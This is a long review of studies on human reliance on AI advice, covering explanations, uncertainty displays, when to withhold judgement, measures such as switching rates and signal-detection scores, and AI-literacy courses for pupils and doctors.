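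In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on two very different tasks. In the first, students chose the missing picture in a grid of shapes. The researchers gave each group ten puzzles, six that the AI got right and four that it got wrong. Students who saw a written explanation caught 16.2% of the AI's errors, meaning they rejected its answer and found the right one. Those who saw the probability the AI gave each option caught 37.5%.

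The overall difference between the four groups with AI help was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.055), although the gap looks large, and each group had only 20 students. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised network, so errors in one group's advice may have been easier to spot. Final accuracy did not differ measurably between the four groups.

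In a smaller study with similar puzzles, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answer and then an explanation, either in writing or as a map of the parts of the picture that most influenced the AI's answer. Seeing the answer raised the students' accuracy from 37% to 50%. The explanation made them more confident but barely changed their accuracy, which was then 49%.

The second task used logic questions from the American law school admission test, with ChatGPT-5 as the adviser. The AI was again right on six questions out of ten.

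| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors caught | Students' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the AI's explanations helped students accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and only this group did better than the AI alone. One likely reason is that students could check each step of a written argument against the written question, but had to turn a description of shapes back into a picture. The tasks also used different AI models and explanations, so the cause remains uncertain. Even with the best explanations, students missed more than half of the AI's errors.

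Explanations that a reader can't check tend to work as persuasion. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that persuasive explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not improve accuracy. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), the more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they were at spotting wrong answers. Participants in that study found the AI's own record of its reasoning less helpful for understanding how it had reached an answer than explanations written separately afterwards.

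People may also judge AI answers by the wrong features. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who worked in teams with AI systems built on older models such as GPT-4.1. The best signs of a correct AI answer included a good understanding of the question and coherent reasoning, but the players' choices followed surface features more closely, such as quotations and wording that resembled the question. Whether the explanation rested on evidence in the question was the only one of the leading signs that predicted both correctness and trust. Players dropped their own wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues. Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random, so easier questions may account for part of this difference.

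A useful explanation gives the reader something to compare with an outside source. In the fact-checking study *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people had both an explanation and the evidence, and some found the AI's errors by comparing the two. Someone on warfarin who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen could do the same if the answer described how ibuprofen affects bleeding and cited the leaflet that covers this. They would learn much less from a fluent paragraph about how carefully the chatbot had weighed the risks.

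### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among twenty sound ones, and a single confidence figure doesn't show which claim is doubtful. People also interpret such figures differently. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. The study asked 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and showed them GPT-4o mini's answers, which were right half the time. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the AI's uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning, or each word. Everyone could open the AI's links and search the web.

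People who saw uncertainty for each step checked less, perhaps because the display felt like a check in itself. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Marking the uncertainty of each word raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. An uncertainty figure for the whole answer made people less sure of their own answers but did not measurably change how often they agreed or checked. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no reliable difference. The displays also differed in design and in how uncertainty was measured, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these results.

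More checking might not have helped on such hard questions. One participant described checking answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. People are unlikely to catch an error with a web search if they can't interpret the results.

Telling people what to check first may work better than marking every doubt. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that groups the doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them and suggests what to do about each. In a test with 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking, the tool made verification more efficient than confidence markings did. The study is small, and the tool can't help with errors it doesn't flag.

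### When to withhold judgement

Sometimes the best response to an AI's answer is to leave the question open. Suppose a right answer gains *G*, a wrong one loses *L*, and "I don't know" does neither. Answering is then worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *L* / (*G* + *L*). This threshold is 50% when gains and losses are equal, and 90% when a wrong answer loses nine times as much as a right one gains.

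A person can also check an answer before accepting or rejecting it, but *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that a thorough check is worthwhile only in a middle range of confidence. Suppose a check takes 4 minutes and always reveals whether the answer is right, accepting a wrong answer wastes 100 minutes, and rejecting a right one wastes 20. Accepting without a check is best if the answer is more than 96% likely to be right, and rejecting without a check is best if it is less than 20% likely, because in both cases the expected loss is under 4 minutes. Checking is best between 20% and 96%.

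Weaker checks can be pointless when the stakes are high. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) explains that a check has no value if neither result would change the decision. Suppose a chatbot's answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. The user can ask a second chatbot, which judges such answers correctly 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of the first's, or spend 10 minutes phoning a pharmacist who will settle the question. The second chatbot's agreement would lower the chance of error to 1.3%, and its disagreement would raise it to 17%. If the stakes are high enough that the user would phone the pharmacist even at 1.3%, there is no point in asking the second chatbot.

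If a mistake would lose the user 50 minutes, the expected loss stays below 10 minutes whatever the second chatbot answers, so the user can act without asking it. If a mistake would lose the user 1,000 minutes, the expected loss is still 13 minutes after the second chatbot agrees, so the user should withhold judgement and phone straight away. The man on warfarin risks a serious bleed, so asking another chatbot would only delay his call.

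AI advice can make people much less willing to withhold judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong.

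In the first four experiments, participants who had access to AI could choose whether to consult it, and in the last its advice appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
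|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have led them to give wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as to answer some they would have skipped. The second experiment also measured confidence. With no money at stake, people with AI averaged 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

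Financial incentives made people more careful with the AI. They consulted it less often when they had the choice, and more of their answers were right. In the third and fourth experiments, they also declined to answer more often, but far less often than people without AI.

With equal gains and losses, people should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. In the second experiment, participants with both AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 74 but were right only 17% of the time. If their ratings roughly reflected probabilities, answering seemed worthwhile to them, and their mistake was overconfidence. Based on the rates in the fourth experiment, participants with AI lost an average of about 6.5 cents per question and those without it lost 0.7 cents, while declining every question would have lost them nothing. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people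 would decline more often if an interface forced them to pause first.

The experiments can't show whether AI does net harm, because the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the same questions correctly. Wrong advice lowered accuracy from 27.5% to 9.2% when no money was at stake. If right advice raised it to 90% (a figure invented for illustration), AI would improve accuracy overall as long as it was right on more than about 23% of questions. Estimating the net effect would require knowing how people respond to right advice, how often AI is wrong on the questions they actually ask, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Someone who takes the wrong pill, for example, is worse off than someone who admits they don't know and phones the pharmacist.

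## Measuring whether people rely on AI appropriately

When an AI is nearly always wrong, as in the experiments about film details, people do best by ignoring it. Such experiments show how people respond to bad advice, but not whether they can tell it from good advice. A measure of appropriate reliance has to cover both.

### Why trust, agreement and accuracy fall short

Trust questionnaires record an attitude, which may stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. Half also saw which words had influenced the AI. They switched to correct advice more often than the others (39% against 30%), but the two groups gave the AI almost the same trust rating, 4.4 and 4.45 out of 7.

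The rate at which people agree with an AI measures how much of its advice they accept, but not which advice. Someone can accept the right number of answers but the wrong ones, like the user described earlier who accepted 80 at random.

Final accuracy matters more to most users, but it can rise for different reasons. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) imagine adding two kinds of explanation to advice from an AI that is right 70% of the time. The table shows what happens to 100 recommendations.

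| | Advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Explanation A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Explanation B | 90 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Both explanations raise accuracy by ten percentage points. With explanation A, people catch all 30 of the AI's errors but also reject 40 of its right answers. With explanation B, they catch no errors, and their accuracy rises only because they accept more of the AI's advice, which is usually right. In both cases, they would be more accurate if they always followed the AI.

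### Switching and holding firm

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that separate these kinds of behaviour. Both require people to answer before seeing the advice and leave out cases where the first answer already matches the advice.

- The *switching rate* covers cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. It is the share of these cases in which the person switched to the correct answer.
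- The *holding-firm rate* covers cases where the first answer was correct and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person kept the correct answer.

(Schemmer and colleagues call them relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.) A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both.

Suppose a student takes a test of yes-or-no questions before and after a course about AI errors. In each test, she and the AI disagree on 40 questions, and the AI is right on 30 of them.

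| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 18 of 30 (60%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Held firm against wrong advice | 4 of 10 (40%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Correct final answers | 22 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

She accepted wrong advice six times before the course and four times after it, so her overreliance fell by a third. Someone who measured only overreliance would call the course a success. But she also rejected correct advice 18 times instead of 12, and ended up with four fewer correct answers. She had become more suspicious of the AI's advice but no better at telling whether it was right, since she followed 60% of both the correct and the wrong advice before the course and 40% of both afterwards.

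The two rates ignore cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake, which can do as much harm as any other error. They are also measured on different questions, since holding firm is counted on questions the person first got right and switching on questions they first got wrong. If the course also taught the student the subject, fewer of her initial answers would be wrong, and the remaining mistakes would probably be on harder questions. Her switching rate could then fall even though she had improved.

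### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, describes what happened to the student more exactly. Suppose she accepts any advice that seems plausible enough to her. Her *discrimination*, written *d′*, is how much more plausible correct advice seems to her, on average, than incorrect advice. Her *criterion*, written *c*, describes how plausible advice must seem before she accepts it. A positive criterion means she is reluctant to accept advice, and a negative one means she accepts it readily.

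Researchers calculate both from the share of correct advice a person accepts, called the hit rate (*H*), and the share of incorrect advice they accept, called the false-alarm rate (*F*):

*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

The function *Z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations from the centre of the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.25 for 60% and −0.25 for 40%. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, the hit rate is the switching rate, and the false-alarm rate is 100% minus the holding-firm rate.

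| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before the course | 60% | 60% | 0 | −0.25 |
| Student after the course | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Student after a better course | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Hotel reviews, advice only | 30% | 28% | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Hotel reviews, with highlighted words | 39% | 31% | 0.23 | 0.40 |

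The course changed only the student's criterion. A better course would have helped her reject more of the wrong advice without making her less willing to accept correct advice, and she would have answered 24 questions correctly.

The last two rows apply the formulas to the group averages in the hotel experiment, so they are approximate. People who saw only the advice kept their own answer 72% of the time when the advice was wrong, and Schemmer and colleagues took this as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. But they also kept their own answer 70% of the time when the advice was correct, so they barely distinguished between the two. The highlighted words may have helped a little. People who saw them switched to correct advice more often, though the evidence for this was borderline (*p* = 0.05), and the change in how often they resisted wrong advice could easily be due to chance.

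Other experiments show why both quantities matter. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people switched to correct advice more often when explanations included similar examples than when they only listed important features. But people who saw examples resisted wrong advice less often than people who saw no explanation, as would happen if examples made people more willing to accept advice. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a text, with different kinds of AI help or none. Performance was similar across these conditions, but the amount of evidence people needed before deciding that the theme was present differed.

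Asking people to answer before they see AI advice can change how they treat it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to estimate the hit and false-alarm rates without asking for a first answer, by comparing people who received advice with others who did not. Suppose 60% of people get a question right alone and 80% get it right with correct advice. The advice raised the figure by 20 points out of a possible 40, so the estimated hit rate is 50%. This method measures reliance across groups, so it can't show whether a particular person relies on AI well.

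### Following too often or in the wrong cases

The switching and holding-firm rates are based on how each choice turned out. If a traveller follows a chatbot that is right about stations 95% of the time and it happens to be wrong, this counts as overreliance, even if she had no better information. A serious mistake also counts the same as a trivial one.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define a person's *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. They then calculate four scores, which can be money, correct answers or anything else that matters:

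- *R*<sub>0</sub>, the better of always following the AI and always keeping one's first answer
- *R*, the score of a rational person who chooses case by case
- *R*<sub>m</sub>, the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did
- *B*, the real person's score

The *reliance loss*, *R* − *R*<sub>m</sub>, comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The *discrimination loss*, *R*<sub>m</sub> − *B*, comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by *R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>, the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

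Suppose that 24 of the student's 40 disagreements with the AI were about arithmetic, where the AI was always right, and 16 were about local rules, where it was right only six times. A rational person who knew this would follow the AI on arithmetic and keep her own answers on local rules, and would get 24 + 10 = 34 right. Always following the AI would give 30.

| | Before the course | After the course |
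|---|---|---|
| Times she followed the AI | 24 | 16 |
| Best possible score (*R*) | 34 | 34 |
| Best score at her reliance level (*R*<sub>m</sub>) | 34 | 26 |
| Her score (*B*) | 22 | 18 |
| Reliance loss, in answers | 0 | 8 |
| Discrimination loss, in answers | 12 | 8 |

Before the course, she followed the AI as often as she should have, but in the wrong cases. The course made her follow it too rarely. After dividing by 34 − 30 = 4, her reliance loss rises from 0 to 2 and her discrimination loss falls from 3 to 2.

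Her discrimination loss fell, but her skill had not improved, because she still followed right and wrong advice equally often. The loss fell only because someone who follows the AI too rarely has less to gain from choosing the right cases. Discrimination loss measures how much a person could gain by choosing better at their current reliance level. *d′* is a better measure of skill.

Guo and colleagues used their method to re-examine an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so making people less trusting in general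 would have done little good.

Another re-examination covered predictions about whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the AI's prediction immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first brought their overall use of the AI closer to the right level but didn't help them choose when to rely on it.

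The method is harder to use than the two simple rates. When every question is different, researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on any particular one. They have to group similar questions, which may underestimate the best possible score, or treat each outcome as if a rational person could have foreseen it, which overestimates it. The method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice may combine parts of both.

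### How studies measure reliance in practice

Researchers have not settled on a single measure. Raees and Papangelis found three views of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they examined. Ten studies compared only the final answer with the advice, which is the traditional view. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two assessed *dominance*, meaning whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the person's decision.

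These views can classify the same behaviour differently. If someone starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice and gives a wrong final answer, the traditional view counts it as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' rates exclude it.

Results were also mixed on whether attempts to improve reliance work. Seven studies found a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Differences in measurement, tasks and participants may explain some of this variation. Nearly all the studies used novices, and almost half used tasks that had little to do with the participants' expertise. Most of the research used questions with one right answer, so it is unclear how to score reliance on a long chatbot answer that is partly right.

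Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, tested a wider set of measures on medical specialists and trainees. They report results from 330 clinicians in four studies, although the numbers they give for the individual studies add up to 314. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis.

One study of AI-assisted diagnosis uses an *influence index*, which is the increase in agreement with the AI between the first and final diagnosis, corrected for chance agreement. It also uses two ratios. *Self-anchoring bias* is the odds of keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice, divided by the odds of switching to the correct answer. *Automation bias* is the odds of giving up a correct answer for wrong advice, divided by the odds of keeping it. A ratio well above 1 indicates a bias.

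| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement with the AI | Switched to the AI's answer | Influence index | Self-anchoring bias | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.13 | 1.90 | 0.21 |
| Heart traces | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.00 | 6.94 | 0.02 |

The knee study shows that agreement with an AI can be a misleading measure of reliance on it. The radiologists' final answers matched the AI's in 71% of cases, but they switched to its answer in only 3%, so they had mostly agreed with it from the start. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they usually kept their own answer, so warning them not to trust AI too much would have been the wrong remedy.

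Campagner and colleagues also calculate a single score for appropriate reliance, which was 0.28 in the knee study and about 0.5 in the others. The knee score may be low partly because of how they calculate it. When a clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the clinician's confidence then rises, so it can't count if the clinician was already certain. The knee radiologists were right 79% of the time before seeing any advice, so they and the AI must both have been right in many cases. Every study except the one on X-rays also used a simulated AI.

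### What a sound test of training needs

A test of training needs to include both correct and incorrect advice, as the student's results show. If all the advice were incorrect, the best strategy would be to reject everything, and the course that made her less accurate would look like a success.

The student's switching rate fell from 60% to 40%, and her holding-firm rate rose from 40% to 60%. The effect of these changes on her score also depends on how often the AI is right when they disagree, as the table shows.

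| Disagreements in which the AI is right | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 40 | 22 | 18 |
| 20 of 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 of 40 | 18 | 22 |

The same change in behaviour looks harmful, neutral or helpful depending on how often the AI is wrong. Many experiments include far more errors than people would meet in ordinary use, which can make suspicion look more useful than it is. The AI in the hotel experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people to tell real faces from synthetic ones with guidance that was also right only half the time.

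Researchers include many errors because an AI that is right 95% of the time would make only about two errors in 40 questions, and an error counts toward the holding-firm rate only if the person's first answer was right. Even ten such cases are too few to estimate one person's rate precisely. A score of 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%, so the student's improvement to 6 out of 10 could easily be chance.

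A realistic test therefore needs many participants or many questions. Researchers can also measure both rates in a test with extra errors, then use them to calculate the results at a realistic error rate, as in the table. This assumes that people behave the same way when errors are rare, but they may not if they notice how often the AI is wrong.

Researchers who test people before and after a course need a control group, because people may improve through practice or because the second test is easier. They should randomly assign some people to a different activity of the same length and compare how much each group's scores change. They can also give half of each group the two tests in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty doesn't look like an effect of the course.

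A test straight after a course measures what people can do while the lesson is fresh. A second test some weeks later would show whether they still tell right advice from wrong or have returned to their old habits. Raees and Papangelis note that most studies measure reliance in one-off interactions, and that researchers have seldom followed how it develops over time.

The later test should also include new tasks. If the student practised on drug interactions with one chatbot, she may have learned only that chatbot's typical mistakes. This could still be useful in a pharmacy that uses the same chatbot, but it would help less after an update or on questions about tax. Testing her on another subject with another AI would show whether she had learned something more general. Part of the test should let people see the advice before they answer, because a course that works only when they have to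 answer first may not help them at home.

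## Courses about AI and its limits

Courses about AI aim to improve *AI literacy*, the knowledge and skills people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. They range from a four-minute text to 20 hours of training for doctors. Researchers have seldom compared how trained and untrained people respond to both correct and incorrect advice, so there is better evidence about what people learn from these courses than about whether they rely on AI more appropriately afterwards.

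### What the courses teach

A typical course explains how a model produces answers, what errors it tends to make, and how to question and verify its answers. The man on warfarin would learn that a chatbot can write confidently about ibuprofen without having looked anything up. He would see examples of invented sources and outdated advice, and practise mentioning his other medicines, asking follow-up questions and comparing the answer with the leaflet.

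In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave Estonian pupils a very short course. The pupils read an explanation that ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text, along with screenshots of ChatGPT's errors and tips on writing prompts.

School courses on machine learning, the method behind most modern AI, go further into how the systems work. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, propose lessons in which pupils sort animal cards by features, draw their sorting rules as a tree and program them. They argue that people can calibrate their trust only if they know roughly what a system can do, when it is likely to succeed and where it fails. Existing lessons seldom go that deep. In a review they cite of 126 school activities, almost 60% of the entries on learning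 from labelled examples involved only using a finished model, pressing buttons or putting a model to work.

The argument is plausible, but Haritz and colleagues don't report a trial of it. A pupil who understands a tree of sorting rules still doesn't know whether a chatbot makes more errors about drug doses or about dates. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests teaching such facts directly, with plain summaries of how well a model is likely to perform, because a benchmark score of 85% means little to most users.

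### Knowledge and behaviour

People can learn a lot from a course without using AI advice any differently. Their behaviour can also change for reasons that a test of knowledge doesn't capture. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, an experiment with LLMimic, a game lasting about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players predict the next word in a text, imitate example answers, and then choose between acceptable answers using a score that stands in for human preferences. They also learn about invented facts, bias and techniques of persuasion.

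Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to a GPT-4o chatbot that tried to influence a decision. It asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money without naming a specific cause, or steered people towards a "featured" hotel. No real money changed hands.

Players rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70 on average, compared with 51.4 for people who watched the video. Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 out of 7 among players and from 4.91 to 4.54 among viewers, with no significant difference between the groups. But across the three situations, the odds that the chatbot would persuade players were 42% lower than for viewers (95% interval, 4% to 65% lower).

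When the chatbot asked for money without giving a cause, 32% of those who had watched the video agreed to pay. If players' odds of agreeing were 42% lower in that case, as they were overall, about 22% of players would have agreed, so the share of people agreeing would fall by less than 42%.

The gain in literacy did not explain this resistance, since Fan and colleagues found that neither literacy scores nor trust predicted whether the chatbot persuaded someone. Another part of the game may have caused the resistance, such as the exercise in which players produced persuasive messages themselves. The literacy questionnaire also may not have measured what players learned.

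Resisting persuasion is also not the same as telling good advice from bad. Players gave in less often in all three situations, including the appeal for charity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may weaken helpful persuasion too. Among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than the others did (an average of $72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). Players may have been more discerning, but the game affected who agreed to pay, so the two groups of payers may have been different kinds of people.

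### A workshop for school pupils

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) observed how 116 pupils at one French school, aged about 13 to 15, used a chatbot. Of these, 76 had first attended a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text and why their answers can be wrong or incomplete. They discussed faulty answers, then worked in small groups to predict whether a prompt would get a good answer, try it and improve it. The other 40 had no workshop.

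Two days after the workshop, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which they could use or replace. The researchers had left important information out of half the prompts and had not told the pupils.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
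| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Discrimination between the two kinds of prompt (*d′*) | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The biggest change was in follow-up questions, which pupils from the workshop asked about twice as often. Those who asked more also tended to give better final answers, a pattern absent in the other group.

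It is less clear whether the pupils became better at spotting incomplete prompts. They accepted significantly fewer of them, but the difference in *d′* was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the workshop affected acceptance of incomplete prompts more than complete ones. Some of the change may therefore reflect a general reluctance to accept suggested prompts.

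The workshop may still have reduced the harm from that reluctance. Pupils who had not attended it scored about four points lower when they replaced a complete prompt than when they used it, probably because they left out something important. Pupils who had attended did not score lower when they replaced the prompt. Clerc and colleagues report that these pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

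Pupils' ratings of their own attitudes to AI and thinking habits did not predict how they used the chatbot or how well they scored. The workshop barely changed their ratings of AI, so a school that evaluated it with only a questionnaire might have concluded that it had almost no effect.

Timetables, rather than random assignment, determined which classes took the workshop, and 27 pupils who attended it missed the later session, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability. The experiment mainly tested whether pupils noticed gaps in a question, which is only one part of judging advice.

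### Trained and untrained people with right and wrong advice

Puppart and Aru cite two early experiments in which short lessons had encouraging results. In the first, Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced overreliance with a short text warning people that an AI did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. Chiang and Yin then studied machine learning lessons for people without technical training in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). In the second experiment Puppart and Aru cite, Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both overreliance and underreliance with a five-minute text. But earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may trust chatbots differently.

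Puppart and Aru therefore tested their text with ChatGPT in October 2024. They randomly assigned 36 pupils in their last year of school to read either the full text or only its general introduction, which described what ChatGPT can do. The pupils then saw eight mathematical puzzles with solutions from GPT-4o, four right and four wrong. They could accept each solution or reject it and choose another answer. The last two rows of the table are approximate because they come from applying the formulas for discrimination and criterion to the group averages.

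| | Full text (19 pupils) | Introduction only (17 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 63% | 81% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Criterion (*c*) | −0.15 | −0.51 |

The full text made pupils warier. They rejected 37% of the correct advice, compared with 19% among the other pupils, a statistically significant difference. They also accepted less wrong advice, but that difference could be due to chance. They were worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice, although the groups were too small to show that the text caused this.

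The study was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The results are compatible with a fall of about 27 percentage points in the acceptance of wrong advice, or a rise of about 13. Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who had read the text in less than 30 seconds, which may have left more careful readers in the trained group. The design put sceptical pupils at a disadvantage, because those who rejected a correct solution could no longer choose the right answer.

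Pupils who read the full text felt they had learned more than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not about its limits. Puppart and Aru suggest the pupils may have known the limits already. If so, knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes did not enable them to find one. In one puzzle, four girls were 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old. ChatGPT's solution gave one girl's age as 6, and 21 of the 36 pupils accepted its answer.

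Taking longer to decide did not clearly help either. Pupils who spent longer on wrong solutions accepted fewer of them, but pupils who spent longer on correct solutions rejected more of them. Thinking longer might make people more suspicious in general, or pupils might have spent longer on solutions they already doubted.

Rejecting wrong advice also has limited value for someone who can't find the right answer. Pupils rejected wrong solutions 69 times but chose the correct answer in only 22 of those cases. Lessons on verification could help if they gave people another source to consult, which these pupils did not have.

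### Trained doctors and planted errors

People can still be misled by wrong AI advice after longer training. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

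The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive unaltered recommendations. For the other 22, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants, including most in each group, consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

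The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the main outcome, a score for diagnostic reasoning. For each patient, doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. The researchers also scored the chosen diagnosis separately.

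| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they differ from the simple gaps between the averages. The averages include the three cases without planted errors, which probably hides some of the harm. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the simple gap of 11.6 points in reasoning would be about 23 points on those cases.

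The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice. It does not show whether the training helped, because both groups had taken the course. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course prevented almost half of the loss. If they would have lost only 14, it prevented none. Measuring the course's effect would require a comparison with untrained doctors.

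The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors with flawed recommendations did worse than they would have done alone. Two related trials can't measure the effect of the course either, because all their participants were trained. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 doctors, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a test of a prompt on 72 doctors.

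In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who had done badly on their own gained the most.

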